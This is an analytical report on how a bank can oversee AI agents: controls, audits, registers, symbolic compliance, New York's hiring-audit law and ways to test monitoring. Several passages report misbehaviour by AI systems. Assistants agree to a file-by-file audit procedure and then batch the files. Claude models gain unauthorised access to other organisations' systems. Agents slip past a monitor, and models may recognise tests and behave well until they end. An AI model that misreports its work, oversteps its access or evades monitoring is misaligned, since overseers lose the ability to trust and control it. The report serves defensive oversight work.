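The head of lending operations owns the control, and a technical team runs the engine. COSO advises firms to separate the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its output, so the supervisor who releases messages cannot edit the rule. In COSO's example of an agent that posts accounting entries, several people must approve a change to the threshold for automatic posting, and staff then check a sample of the results. The bank follows the same steps when it changes the rule.

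For each held message, the evidence consists of the recipient, a stored copy, the version of the rule, the supervisor's name, the times she opened and released it, and her reason. The bank may need more if she uses AI to decide. COSO distinguishes a manager who repeats the work herself from one who approves it using only an AI system's output. If she uses only the output, the firm is relying on the AI system as part of its evidence, so it should also keep the prompt, configuration and model version. COSO drew this distinction for financial reporting, but it applies equally well to a supervisor who reads only an AI summary of an attachment, so the bank should keep the same records for that summary.

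The bank also decides in advance which results require action:

| Measure | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Outside messages that skipped the hold | 1 | The security operations centre opens an incident |
| Messages released within ten seconds | 5% in a week | The head of lending operations reviews those decisions |
| Messages waiting more than four hours | 10 at once | The head of lending operations adds a reviewer |
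| Reports with a wrong loan total | 2% in a month | The technical team retests the agent |

COSO suggests that "control failure" may have to be redefined for generative AI, from pass or fail to acceptable ranges for several measures. Ranges make sense for the accuracy of the agent's reports, because no current model gets every report right, but much less sense for the hold, which is ordinary software and should catch every message.

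The auditor then tests whether the hold worked for the whole quarter. The reporting agent reads customer records in every task, so every outside message from its account should have been held. The mail server lists 1,240 such messages, but the hold log lists 1,233. The seven missing from the log are calendar invitations with a lending report attached, which travel by a route the engine does not check.

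The result of the audit depends heavily on which list the auditor samples. If the auditor had picked 40 messages from the hold log, all 40 would have been in order, because the log contains only messages that the engine held. A sample of 40 from the mail server's list would have had about a 20% chance of including one of the seven.

The seven invitations go to the incident team. COSO recommends a remediation log that records the problem, its root cause, the correction and the results of later tests. The root cause is that a supplier's update in May gave the agent a calendar tool, and nobody at the bank filed a change request. The technical team extends the hold to invitations and lists every other tool that could send something outside the bank. The auditor then has a test agent try each route and compares the two lists again a month later.

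### Risk register

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a risk register as a list of each material risk, its owner, its controls, the remaining risk the firm accepts and the date of each review. The bank can add an entry for the reporting agent, with customer-data leaks as the risk and the hold as the control.

The entry can become outdated before its next review date. If the agent gets a new tool in May and the next review is the following March, the entry could be wrong for ten months. COSO recommends "living" registers that firms update whenever a model, data source or configuration changes. The bank could have its trace system reopen the entry when a new tool or model version appears.

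A register also doesn't show whether the controls it lists work. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a penalty on FIIG Securities, an Australian firm, for an incident response plan that nobody had tested.

### Access review

In an access review, managers periodically confirm that each account still needs its permissions. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) recommends that a firm's inventory include a review date for every AI identity. Such a review can reveal an agent that was given access to payroll records for a trial last year and still has it.

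The approval form is less likely to prevent a leak, because a manager who considers each permission separately will approve access to both the loan records and email. The form should also include a question about what the agent could do with both permissions together.

Managers also cannot review an agent's permissions if the agent works through someone else's account. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) quotes a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell human activity from AI agent activity.

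Removing a permission can also take time. Wiggers (2026), in *Five Questions, Five Drills*, built a small agent on Microsoft's cloud and withdrew its access to a data store while the agent was running. In this single run, the agent could still read the data for 60 seconds. According to Microsoft's documentation, such changes can take up to ten minutes, in which an agent that opens 50 records a minute could read another 500. To stop an agent at once, the bank needs to be able to block the agent's requests at the gateway they pass through.

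### Change management

Under change management, staff describe a proposed change, test it and get approval before it goes live. COSO extends this to an agent's prompts, thresholds and data sources, with a version history and a way to restore earlier versions. This would catch a developer who rewrites the agent's instructions without telling anyone.

The process starts with a request, which a supplier may not send when it updates its model. In one of COSO's illustrative cases, a legal team uses AI to find clauses in contracts, and a supplier's update to the text-recognition software makes the results worse. Quarterly monitoring reveals the problem, and the team restores the old version within 24 hours. With quarterly checks, though, the fault could have gone unnoticed for almost three months.

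An AI system can start making errors even when nothing in it has changed. In another COSO case, an AI process estimates a company's unpaid costs from past invoices. One supplier switches from monthly to quarterly bills, and the process stops recording the monthly cost. Accountants notice the omission when they compare the month's figures with what they expected. Microsoft also warns that an agent can lose accuracy "without a single code change" as users start to make new kinds of requests.

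The bank can deal with both problems by automatically opening a change request when there are signs of a change, such as a new model version in the traces or a drop in the agent's score on a fixed set of test tasks that it repeats every week. The change would already be live, so the bank also has to decide whether the agent should keep working while someone investigates.

### Supplier review

Banks usually examine a supplier before they buy and then at intervals, using questionnaires and documents such as SOC 2 reports. These checks can show whether the supplier protects its servers, but they reveal little about how the supplier's model will handle the bank's lending reports next month.

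The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks keep monitoring a supplier's model and comparing its output with real outcomes, even if the supplier withholds the code and data. The guidance excludes agents, but banks can apply this advice to them.

COSO says that changes by suppliers may call for a duty to notify customers or for independent checks. The bank could ask for 30 days' notice of a new model, a list of any new tools and the right to keep the old version while it runs its tests. A small bank may have too little bargaining power to get those terms. It would then have to rely on its own weekly tests, which also cover changes the supplier doesn't know about, such as another company's update to a model the supplier rents from it.

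### Internal audit

According to the Federal Reserve, internal auditors should judge whether model testing is rigorous and effective, and should generally not repeat it. This division of work also suits AI agents, but the usual timing and sample sizes need to change.

Suppose auditors examine the reporting agent's work from January to March, and the supplier replaces the model in April. For the rest of the year, the bank has a favourable report on an agent it no longer uses. An annual audit can still assess whether the bank notices and tests such changes, because that process should stay fairly stable even when the agent's behaviour shifts every week.

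Audit samples are also too small to catch rare failures reliably. If an agent misstates a borrower's debts in one report out of 1,000, a random sample of 40 has a 4% chance of including such a report. Where a program can do the comparison, as with the mail server's list and the hold log, auditors should check every item and use samples only for questions that need judgement.

Software can also collect the evidence. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Trust OS* that gathering evidence by hand for a certification such as SOC 2 typically takes over 100 hours per audit, and that any later change to the system can make the evidence out of date. They propose automated probes that keep checking settings, along with a search of existing monitoring data for unregistered AI systems. To protect privacy, the probes read only settings and similar technical details, never prompts or customer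 data. They could therefore confirm that the bank's hold is switched on, but could not detect that a report went to the wrong person. The proposal is conceptual, and one author gives an email address at a compliance-software business.

### Microsoft's architecture

In August 2026 Microsoft published a design that joins these activities into a continuous loop. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* describes its four functions, which correspond closely to the parts of the bank's control:

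| Function | What happens | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | People set requirements and classify risks | The rule on customer data |
| Control | Software applies access limits and rules while the agent runs | The hold on outgoing messages |
| Visibility | Monitoring records what the agent does | The traces and the mail server's log |
| Proof | Staff turn those records into evidence for audits and investigations | The comparison of the two lists |

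Microsoft's design covers nine areas: policy, data, models, observability, evaluations, security, identity and access, audit and compliance, and agents. It uses Microsoft's own products, including Foundry for running agents, Entra ID for identities, Purview for data and Defender for security. Microsoft therefore benefits if customers adopt the whole design. InfoQ notes that the NIST AI Risk Management Framework covers similar concerns without tying a firm to one supplier.

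An AI agent can have all the right settings and still break a rule. Microsoft's November 2026 post *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* gives the example of an agent that offers a new loan to a customer who has just disclosed financial hardship. A dashboard that checks only whether the agent uses an approved model would show no problem.

Even a settings check may not block violations. Microsoft's policy tool has an "Audit" mode that only reports violations, and a "Deny" mode that prevents new ones but leaves existing ones in place until someone fixes them. The bank's compliance team has to know which mode each policy uses before counting it as a preventive control.

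Some protections also depend on how an agent logs in. According to Microsoft's documentation, Purview applies its data security policies to Foundry requests that identify the user behind them. Other requests only appear in Purview's audit and activity records. If the bank's overnight agent runs under its own account and its developers haven't added the user's details, Purview might record what the agent does with customer data without restricting it.

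Microsoft offers a preview tool for testing whether a control works. It turns a written policy into lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, and gives one score for forbidden actions and another for wrongly refused requests.

A firm that buys the products still has to build some of the controls itself. Wiggers sorts the controls in his tests into those that Microsoft's platform enforces, those the customer has to assemble from Microsoft's parts, and those the customer has to write. Neither the InfoQ article nor Microsoft's post reports whether firms that use the architecture have fewer incidents.

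### When each agent passes but the overall result is unfair

All the processes above examine one agent, account or supplier at a time. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) argues that this is not enough when many agents contribute to the same outcome. The paper, from the AI laboratory of the Spanish bank Santander, uses lending as its main example.

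Some loan applicants have a "thin file", meaning a short credit history. Suppose they are just as creditworthise on average as other applicants, but lenders can estimate their creditworthiness less precisely. Each agent lowers an applicant's score to allow for this uncertainty:

score = *μ* − *λs* + *ε*

Here *μ* is the agent's estimate of creditworthiness, *s* is the uncertainty, *λ* is how strongly the agent penalises uncertainty, and *ε* is random error. The agent approves every applicant whose score reaches a threshold. The control on each agent checks that two applicants with the same score, in the same circumstances, get the same decision. Every agent always passes this check, but applicants with little credit history get lower scores and fewer loans.

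Suppose the threshold is 0.40, *λ* is 0.3, and *s* is 0.65 for applicants with thin files and 0.30 for others. Ignoring random error, an applicant with a thin file needs an estimate of 0.595 to get a loan, while anyone else needs 0.49. If losses make the agents more cautious and *λ* rises to 0.5, the required estimates become 0.725 and 0.55, so the gap widens.

de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 such agents that all reacted to the same signal about the bank's losses. Over 400 steps, the difference in approval rates between the two groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. No agent ever failed its own check. In a second version, a monitor measured the difference across all the agents. Whenever it exceeded 5 points, the system restricted some agents and corrected the rest, which kept the difference at 5.2 points.

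The paper relies on a mathematical counterexample and simulations. The simulations use invented data, with no real loan decisions, and their agents are simple formulas rather than language models. The counterexample proves that individual checks cannot guarantee a fair overall result. But the simulated gap grew because the researchers made the agents steadily more cautious, so the 41-point figure does not measure how large the problem is at real banks. The monitor also had perfect information about the gap, and the researchers did not estimate what the restrictions would cost in lost business.

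Even a single agent with this formula would produce the basic unfairness. Having many agents makes it worse when they all respond to the same signal, and harder to notice when each has a different owner. Part of the solution is therefore an ordinary comparison of approval rates across groups for the bank's lending as a whole, whatever software made the decisions.

The researchers also propose a more general warning sign, which compares what a group of agents does with what the bank expects:

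*M*₂ = 1 − *D* / log 2

*D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. *M*₂ is 1 when the sets match and 0 when they have nothing in common. Suppose the bank expects its lending agents to approve 70% of applications, refer 20% to a person and reject 10%. One week they approve 50%, refer 20% and reject 30%. *M*₂ is then 0.95, close to its maximum even though rejections have tripled, so the bank would have to set its alarm threshold carefully.

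In a second simulation, *M*₂ raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before the agents broke a limit on forbidden actions. A monitor that counted only the forbidden actions gave 12 steps' warning. However, the researchers designed the simulated agents to change their harmless behaviour first, which favours *M*₂. The measure can also miss discrimination. If rejections rise for one group and fall equally for another, the overall proportions stay the same, so *M*₂ remains at 1 unless the bank calculates it separately for each group.

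### Extend existing processes or create a separate function?

COSO extends its existing framework "instead of creating a separate governance framework". The main advantage is that existing teams have authority, budgets and auditors who check their work. A head of lending operations, for example, is also more likely to take responsibility for an agent if its risks are listed in the same register as the department's other risks. With a separate AI office, she might assume that someone else is watching the agent, while the office lacks the power to stop it.

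The US Federal Reserve's current guidance does not cover AI agents. It leaves the controls for them, and for other systems outside its scope, to a bank's own risk management. According to the law firm Davis Polk, US bank supervisors have also promised to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. A bank that builds a large separate structure for overseeing agents now may have to change it when new guidance arrives.

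The main argument for a separate function is expertise. A compliance officer who has never read a trace cannot seriously challenge the team that runs the agent, and few departments can afford their own specialist. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that governance may become a "performative exercise" without insight into how an AI system behaves. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that large firms are recruiting senior risk officers to maintain AI risk registers and inventories.

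Some work also does not fit within a single department. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues list nine elements that a bank with many agents needs at a minimum. Several extend familiar records, such as an inventory of agents and a table of what each may do. But a map of how the agents depend on one another and a monitor for their combined results cross departmental boundaries. The researchers still place this work within the three lines, with the business collecting the data, risk specialists advising on it, and the chief risk officer or a risk committee being accountable for it.

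The two options are partly compatible, since COSO itself recommends a committee from legal, compliance, IT, risk and the business to approve important uses of AI. The most sensible arrangement for the bank is probably to leave each control with its current owner and add a small specialist team under the chief risk officer. That team would help other departments read traces, maintain the map of agents and monitor their combined results. It would also need the authority to pause an agent even if the department using it objects.

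A company with 50 employees can't staff such a team. *The Integrator Advantage*, which addresses small and medium-sized firms, suggests a minimum set of controls that includes a register of agents, a business owner and a technical owner for each agent, rules for human approval, and a way to shut the agent down. One manager could maintain all of this alongside other duties, though someone else would need to check that manager's work.

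## Does AI oversight become a formality in practice?

A bank can give every agent a register entry, an owner and a committee without changing what the agents do. Sociologists have studied this kind of gap between procedure and practice since the 1970s, and their explanations don't depend on anyone being dishonest.

### How procedures drift away from the work

In their classic 1977 paper, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. These structures bring legitimacy, and with it resources, stability and a better chance of survival. They can also get in the way of daily work, so organisations keep the two separate, which sociologists call decoupling.

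Suppose a bank sets up an AI committee because investors expect one. The committee meets once a quarter, but regional managers need lending reports every morning. If every change to the agent had to wait for a meeting, the reports could stop for weeks. The lending department therefore makes its changes and sends the committee a summary afterwards. The minutes are complete and everyone has acted reasonably, but no decision about the agent has depended on the committee. The bank has a reason not to inspect this arrangement closely, because an inspection would reveal that the committee has had no effect on the agent.

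Michael Power, an accounting scholar, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why auditors might not notice either. They cannot observe everything an organisation does, so they mostly examine its system of controls, and the organisation learns to produce whatever makes that system easy to audit. An auditor could confirm that a supervisor's name appears beside all 1,233 emails in the hold log without checking whether customer data left the bank.

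Lauren Edelman studied how US employers responded to civil rights law. The law banned discrimination but did not specify how employers should comply, and many created equal-opportunity offices and written policies. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges gradually came to accept such offices and policies as evidence of fair treatment without checking whether they worked. Symbolic compliance can thus change what a law requires in practice. The EU's AI Act could have the same problem where it lets banks rely on their existing financial governance.

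Two recent papers apply these ideas to AI, though neither measures how common the problem is. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that as regulatory pressure grows, firms add visible structures without gaining matching control over their systems. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) uses a mathematical model of AI vendors, the firms that deploy their products and a regulator that relies on evidence. The model predicts partial compliance, with marketing in place of proper reporting, when audit rights are weak and customers cannot easily switch vendors.

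There is some evidence that companies may benefit from overstating what they do with AI. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) examined Chinese companies whose public statements seemed to exaggerate their actual use of AI. These companies were more likely to receive government innovation subsidies, and a link with regulators' inquiries appeared only two periods later. The exaggeration concerned their use of AI, not their oversight of it, and the researchers had to estimate it indirectly.

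### What companies report about themselves

If the theory applies to AI oversight, formal policies should be common and the ability to apply them less common. Two surveys from autumn 2026 broadly fit that pattern.

The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) released the first survey on 15 September. *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) gives the main figures, from 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. The second survey, from IBM (2026), covered large organisations in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives for it between 14 and 24 September, according to *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026).

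| Sample | Reported figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US | 98% have a formal AI governance policy | Whether the policy covers agents |
| US | 26% cannot detect unauthorised agents in their systems | Whether the other 74% really can |
| US | 47% have seen governance bypassed to meet a deadline | How often, and for how risky a system |
| US | 92% found problems where they held formal assurance reviews | How serious the problems were |
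| Europe and Middle East | 80% had an AI incident reach the board or top executives in the past year | How many incidents each firm had |
| Europe and Middle East | 40% of those changed their AI governance policy or framework in response | Whether the rest fixed the problem in another way |

Both sponsors benefit when executives worry about governance. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023) advertises help with AI accountability, and IBM sells AI technology and consulting. All the answers are self-reported. The US figures of 26% and 47% come from only 202 respondents, so their margin of error would be six or seven percentage points even if EY had picked the companies at random.

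The US figures do imply some decoupling. Only 2% of the companies lack a policy, so at least 24% have a policy but cannot detect unauthorised agents. By the same reasoning, at least 45% have a policy that someone has bypassed. The true share may be higher, because the 47% reported in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) covers only decision-makers who know of a bypass. Participants in NIST's workshops had described the same pressure to release products quickly.

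Many of the policies may also predate the agents. Neely reports that 91% of the companies are piloting or deploying agents, and that roughly half of those companies have not updated their governance to address the risks of agents.

The 92% figure suggests the opposite. Neely adds that the reviews changed deployment decisions, so oversight in those companies was more than a formality. But this is also the figure most useful for promoting EY's own business. It doesn't show how many deployments were reviewed, and companies may have chosen to review the ones they already doubted.

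IBM's survey question can't distinguish real correction from formality. The 40% is a share of the 80% who had an incident reach senior leaders, so about 32% of all respondents had such an incident and changed a policy or framework, while 48% had one and reported no such change. As Nordqvist points out, an unchanged policy does not mean that nobody fixed anything. The bank's repairs after its overnight incident, for example, required no change to its governance policy. Conversely, a company that rewrote its policy but left the agent alone would count among the 40%.

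In IBM's survey, 98% of executives said that their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. But when IBM asked which role was responsible for bad outcomes from agents, only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. Board-level responsibility alone does little to help an analyst who needs someone to stop an agent at 02:00.

Larger samples do not remove the problem of self-reporting. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Of these, 32% believed that people in their company used AI in ways the compliance team would not approve of. One manager at a Canadian healthcare company admitted to uploading company information to an AI app despite understanding the security risk. The compliance team would not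 have learned of this from a written ban or a complete set of signed policy forms.

### What New York's hiring law produced

Observed behaviour is better evidence than survey answers, but companies rarely publish records of how they oversee agents. The closest comparison is New York City's Local Law 144, which has governed automated hiring tools since July 2023 and requires employers to publish compliance documents. Most of these tools only score or select job applicants, so this evidence shows how firms respond to a duty to audit AI, not how well they monitor agents.

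New York City's AI hiring law requires an employer that uses an AI hiring tool to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

The main statistic is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

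impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3, keep using the tool and still comply with this law.

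For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for these documents and found 116 audits in 44 reports that employers, vendors and auditors had published by early November 2024. The audits covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of those companies use applicant-tracking software.

The law covers that software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that decides its tool is one factor among several doesn't have to publish anything, and outsiders cannot check that decision. Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier researchers who called this "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't show whether the employer broke the law. The EU's AI Act handles one similar decision better, because a provider that claims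 an exemption from the high-risk rules must document its reasons.

In 53% of the published audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.8, an unflattering result for the employer. If employers had only wanted to appear fair, many could have tried harder to avoid publishing such results.

### Audits that did not test the tool

Some audits did not include a real test. The law lets auditors use artificial test data when there are too few real applicants for a statistically significant audit, and auditors did so in 16% of the reports. In some cases, they invented applicants and gave them scores from a random-number function in Python.

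An audit that gives invented applicants random scores will nearly always look good. About half of each group will score above the median, so each group's rate will be close to 0.5 and the impact ratios close to 1, however biased the real tool may be. Another set of test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Gerchick and colleagues doubt that such results have any relationship to the tools' effects in practice. They do not say how many audits used random scores or whether anyone intended to mislead.

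Other audits used real applicants, but not necessarily the employer's own. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even though each employer can set its own passing score. Audit reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses. An employer can therefore publish a valid audit that contains little or no information about its own hiring.

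Missing data can change the result as well. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those applicants out of the ratios. If *s* is the number of people selected from a group, *n* the number who applied and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies within these limits:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

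In the earlier example, the result could change if the sex of another 50 applicants were unknown. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 40 ÷ 150, or 27%. If it selected them all, the rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 60%. If the men's rate stayed at 50%, the impact ratio could range from 0.53 to 1.2, so the published figure of 0.8 wouldn't establish whether the tool selected men or women at a higher rate.

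Gerchick and colleagues applied the same method to the published audits that disclosed how much data was missing. The lower limit fell below 0.8 for 70% of the impact ratios. That calculation assumes all the missing applicants belong to a single group, which is unlikely. When the researchers instead spread the missing applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

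One auditor also gave tools pass marks even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. Employers may have dropped tools that failed or kept those results private, but readers who see only passes cannot tell whether the auditor would ever fail a tool.

The rules are part of the problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they largely let the auditor decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer that wants a lenient audit can look for an auditor who will make those choices in its favor.

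AI can also produce empty attestations. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told AI assistants to open each file in a set individually, as an auditor might when reviewing records. The assistants agreed, then processed the files in a batch. Under the default instructions, none of the six models followed the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, agreed in all ten trials and batched the files each time. But the models obeyed instructions about keeping an audit trail 97% of the time.

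Removing the tools that let the assistants delegate work was the best remedy Shin tested, raising compliance with the procedure from 0% to 75%. Ten trials per model would be a small sample, and newer models may behave differently. The risk for the bank is still clear. If its auditor asks an assistant to read 40 traces one by one, the evidence that it did so is the log of its tool calls, not its own statement.

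### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, also had procedures it did not use. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective".

The agency had examined 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. According to DLA Piper, the agency had a formal workbook for such reviews but didn't use it, and could have consulted the city's technology office but didn't.

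The agency relied mainly on complaints to find violations, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the agency. This is a serious weakness in any monitoring system that depends on public reports, because problems can exist even when few complaints arrive. A bank that judged its AI agents by how often staff complained about them would have the same weakness.

New York's state agencies have had similar difficulties with their own use of AI. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* reports that, according to an earlier audit, the agencies had an AI policy but had not regularly audited their systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. Only the motor vehicle department had its own oversight policy, and it exempted its facial recognition system from review. BABL AI sells bias audits and produced 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected,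 so it has a commercial interest in such findings.

A follow-up audit found that New York City had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 (City & State, 2026). The city had defined AI, set up a steering committee and started a process for assessing risks. But some risk assessments were voluntary, and the city still relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used.

### The case for paperwork

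Procedures that nobody uses today can still create owners, budgets and records that matter later. Edelman's research on employers is compatible with this, since the people hired to run a symbolic office may start to push for real change. The evidence is stronger for records than for owners or budgets.

Outsiders can use records to find problems that the people responsible missed. The state's auditors found their 17 potential problems by rereading documents the city agency already had. Gerchick and colleagues could expose the random scores only because the law required the audits to be published. They could not examine audits that employers had not published.

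*Governance-as-Code* (2026) found the same thing inside companies. The researchers built software that checks AI systems against the EU's AI Act and tried it on two systems already in use. It reproduced the findings of a manual expert audit with much less labour. The companies' existing documentation already contained the information needed to spot the failures, but it didn't identify them as failures, and nobody had acted on it. The researchers tested their own tool on only two systems, but the results illustrate both the value of records and their limits.

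Although 98% of executives have boards with formal responsibility, only 17% named even the most common choice of owner for agents' failures. This suggests that formal responsibility often stops at the board, without clear ownership below it.

Regulation does seem to prompt companies to spend on governance. In IBM's survey, 41% of executives in the EU said they were accelerating investment in governance ahead of the AI Act's high-risk obligations, more than a year before those apply. That doesn't show that the money improves oversight. An earlier survey from EY (2025) linked more advanced governance measures to better business results, with 81% of respondents reporting improved innovation. But the link may exist because successful companies can afford more governance, and improved innovation isn't evidence that anyone caught a harmful action.

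Paperwork also takes up time that people could spend on more useful checks. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a workshop in which practitioners sorted 14 ways of meeting AI rules by impact and effort. They rated technical documentation, data governance and risk management as low in impact and high in effort, and human oversight and monitoring as high in impact for relatively little effort. These are opinions from one workshop, and the people who write documentation may underrate it because its main users are auditors and investigators. Still, if staff see a form as box-ticking, they will probably fill it in that way, and the record will be less useful when someone needs it. The paper also reports that practitioners engaged better when they understood the purpose of a requirement.

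A weak record can do harm if people trust its conclusion without checking the data behind it. One hiring vendor wrote that its bias audit had ensured its screening features were free of bias, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. A job seeker or employer who believed that claim would have been better off with no audit. The bank should therefore keep the underlying data with every verdict on its own agents, so that a later reader can dispute the verdict.

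Old records may soon matter more in New York. The city agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency now has a new commissioner, more staff, more money and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now and decide which records to preserve before the agency contacts them. Some published audits are already gone because employers and auditors often posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one. Gerchick and colleagues saved copies of most of what they found, but one report disappeared before they could archive it.

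## How can an organisation test whether its monitoring works?

Many of the figures that a monitoring team reports, such as alerts closed or traces reviewed, would look much the same whether or not the monitoring worked. If the bank's automated reviewer stopped detecting false statements, there would be fewer open alerts and the monthly report might look better. The bank needs measures that get worse when its oversight gets worse. The most useful are coverage, the detection rate, the results of random audits of unflagged activity, the time to detect and contain harm, and how often a finding changes a decision. The monitoring team can make any of these look better than it is, so someone outside the team should set the tests, which at the bank could be internal audit.

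### Coverage

To calculate coverage, the bank needs a count of agent activity from a source other than its monitoring system, such as its model supplier's bill. If the bill lists 2.4 million model calls in a month and the traces that the reviewers read contain 2.16 million, coverage is 90%. The bank can then compare the two counts account by account to find the missing 240,000 calls.

The bill leaves out agents that use another supplier, but the bank can use two incomplete lists of agents to estimate how many are on neither. Suppose a search of network records finds 40 agents, a search of identity records finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The identity search found 24 of the 40 agents on the network list, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the bank's agents, there are 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50. Together the lists contain 46 different agents, so about four are missing from both. This assumes that the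 two searches miss agents independently. Both searches would miss an agent on an employee's personal phone, so the true number is probably higher.

The easiest way to raise the coverage figure is to leave awkward activity out of the total. Internal audit should therefore choose the independent count and list everything it excludes. An outside review in the summer of 2026 estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring before the company expanded its coverage (Constantin, 2026, *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI’s agents could slip past its monitor*).

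A company can also leave records out of its checks by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan relied on AI agents to find these transcripts, and that they missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling files for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

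Anthropic then widened the scan to about 481 million transcripts. Software searched these for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million the software flagged. The wider scan found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

### Detection rate

An organisation can estimate a scan's detection rate by checking whether it finds known incidents again, but finding four out of four does not establish a high detection rate. A method that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of catching four in a row. All four incidents also happened in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are a poor guide to how well the scan would find a different kind of problem.

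For a larger test, the bank could plant cases by copying 50 real traces, changing one detail in each, such as the recipient of a report or the balance of a loan, and mixing the copies into the reviewer's daily work. If the reviewer flags 45, its detection rate is 90%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. The copies should use invented customers. Internal audit also needs a confidential list of the planted cases so that it can stop anyone from suspending a real agent or notifying a regulator over one.

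The test should continue until someone decides what to do about the case. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how people at AI companies examine what the models flag and choose a response, so a harmful action can get past either the models or the people. In the earlier bank example, two automated reviewers sent 72 of 100 harmful actions to analysts. If the analysts recognise three-quarters of those, the whole process catches 54 of the 100.

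A monitoring team can raise its test score by planting obvious cases, or by adjusting the reviewer until it catches the cases from last quarter's test. Internal audit should write new cases for each test and keep them from the team until the test is over. It should also report results for each type of problem, because the overall detection rate can be high even if the reviewer always misses one type.

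An agent can also spoil a test by recognising it and behaving well until it is over. In a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2026) raised the concern that tests become less sensitive when models recognise them. Altered copies of real traces partly avoid this problem, because no agent has to misbehave during the test. But the automated reviewer is often a model as well, and it might recognise an artificial case.

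### What a random audit can rule out

People can only plant problems that they have thought of. To find others, the bank can read a random sample of the traces that its reviewers did not flag. Suppose internal audit reads 3,000 traces out of a million and finds no violation. If a share *p* of all the traces contain one, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

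(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 traces, the 95% upper bound *p* is about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. If the true share were any higher, an audit of this size would find at least one violation more than 95% of the time. Across a million traces, a share of 1 in 1,000 would still mean about 1,000 violations.

| Traces read without finding a violation | 95% upper bound | Violations this allows in a million traces | Reading time at ten minutes per trace |
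|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | About 10,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 100 | 5,000 hours |

The real number of violations may be much lower than the bound, so the auditors can't tell whether the bank has none or several hundred. If they find one violation, the best estimate is about 333 in the million traces, and the upper bound rises to about 1,600.

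These figures assume that the auditors recognise every violation they read. If they notice only half, the upper bound doubles to about 2,000 violations in a million traces. Internal audit can check how many they notice by planting violations in the sample.

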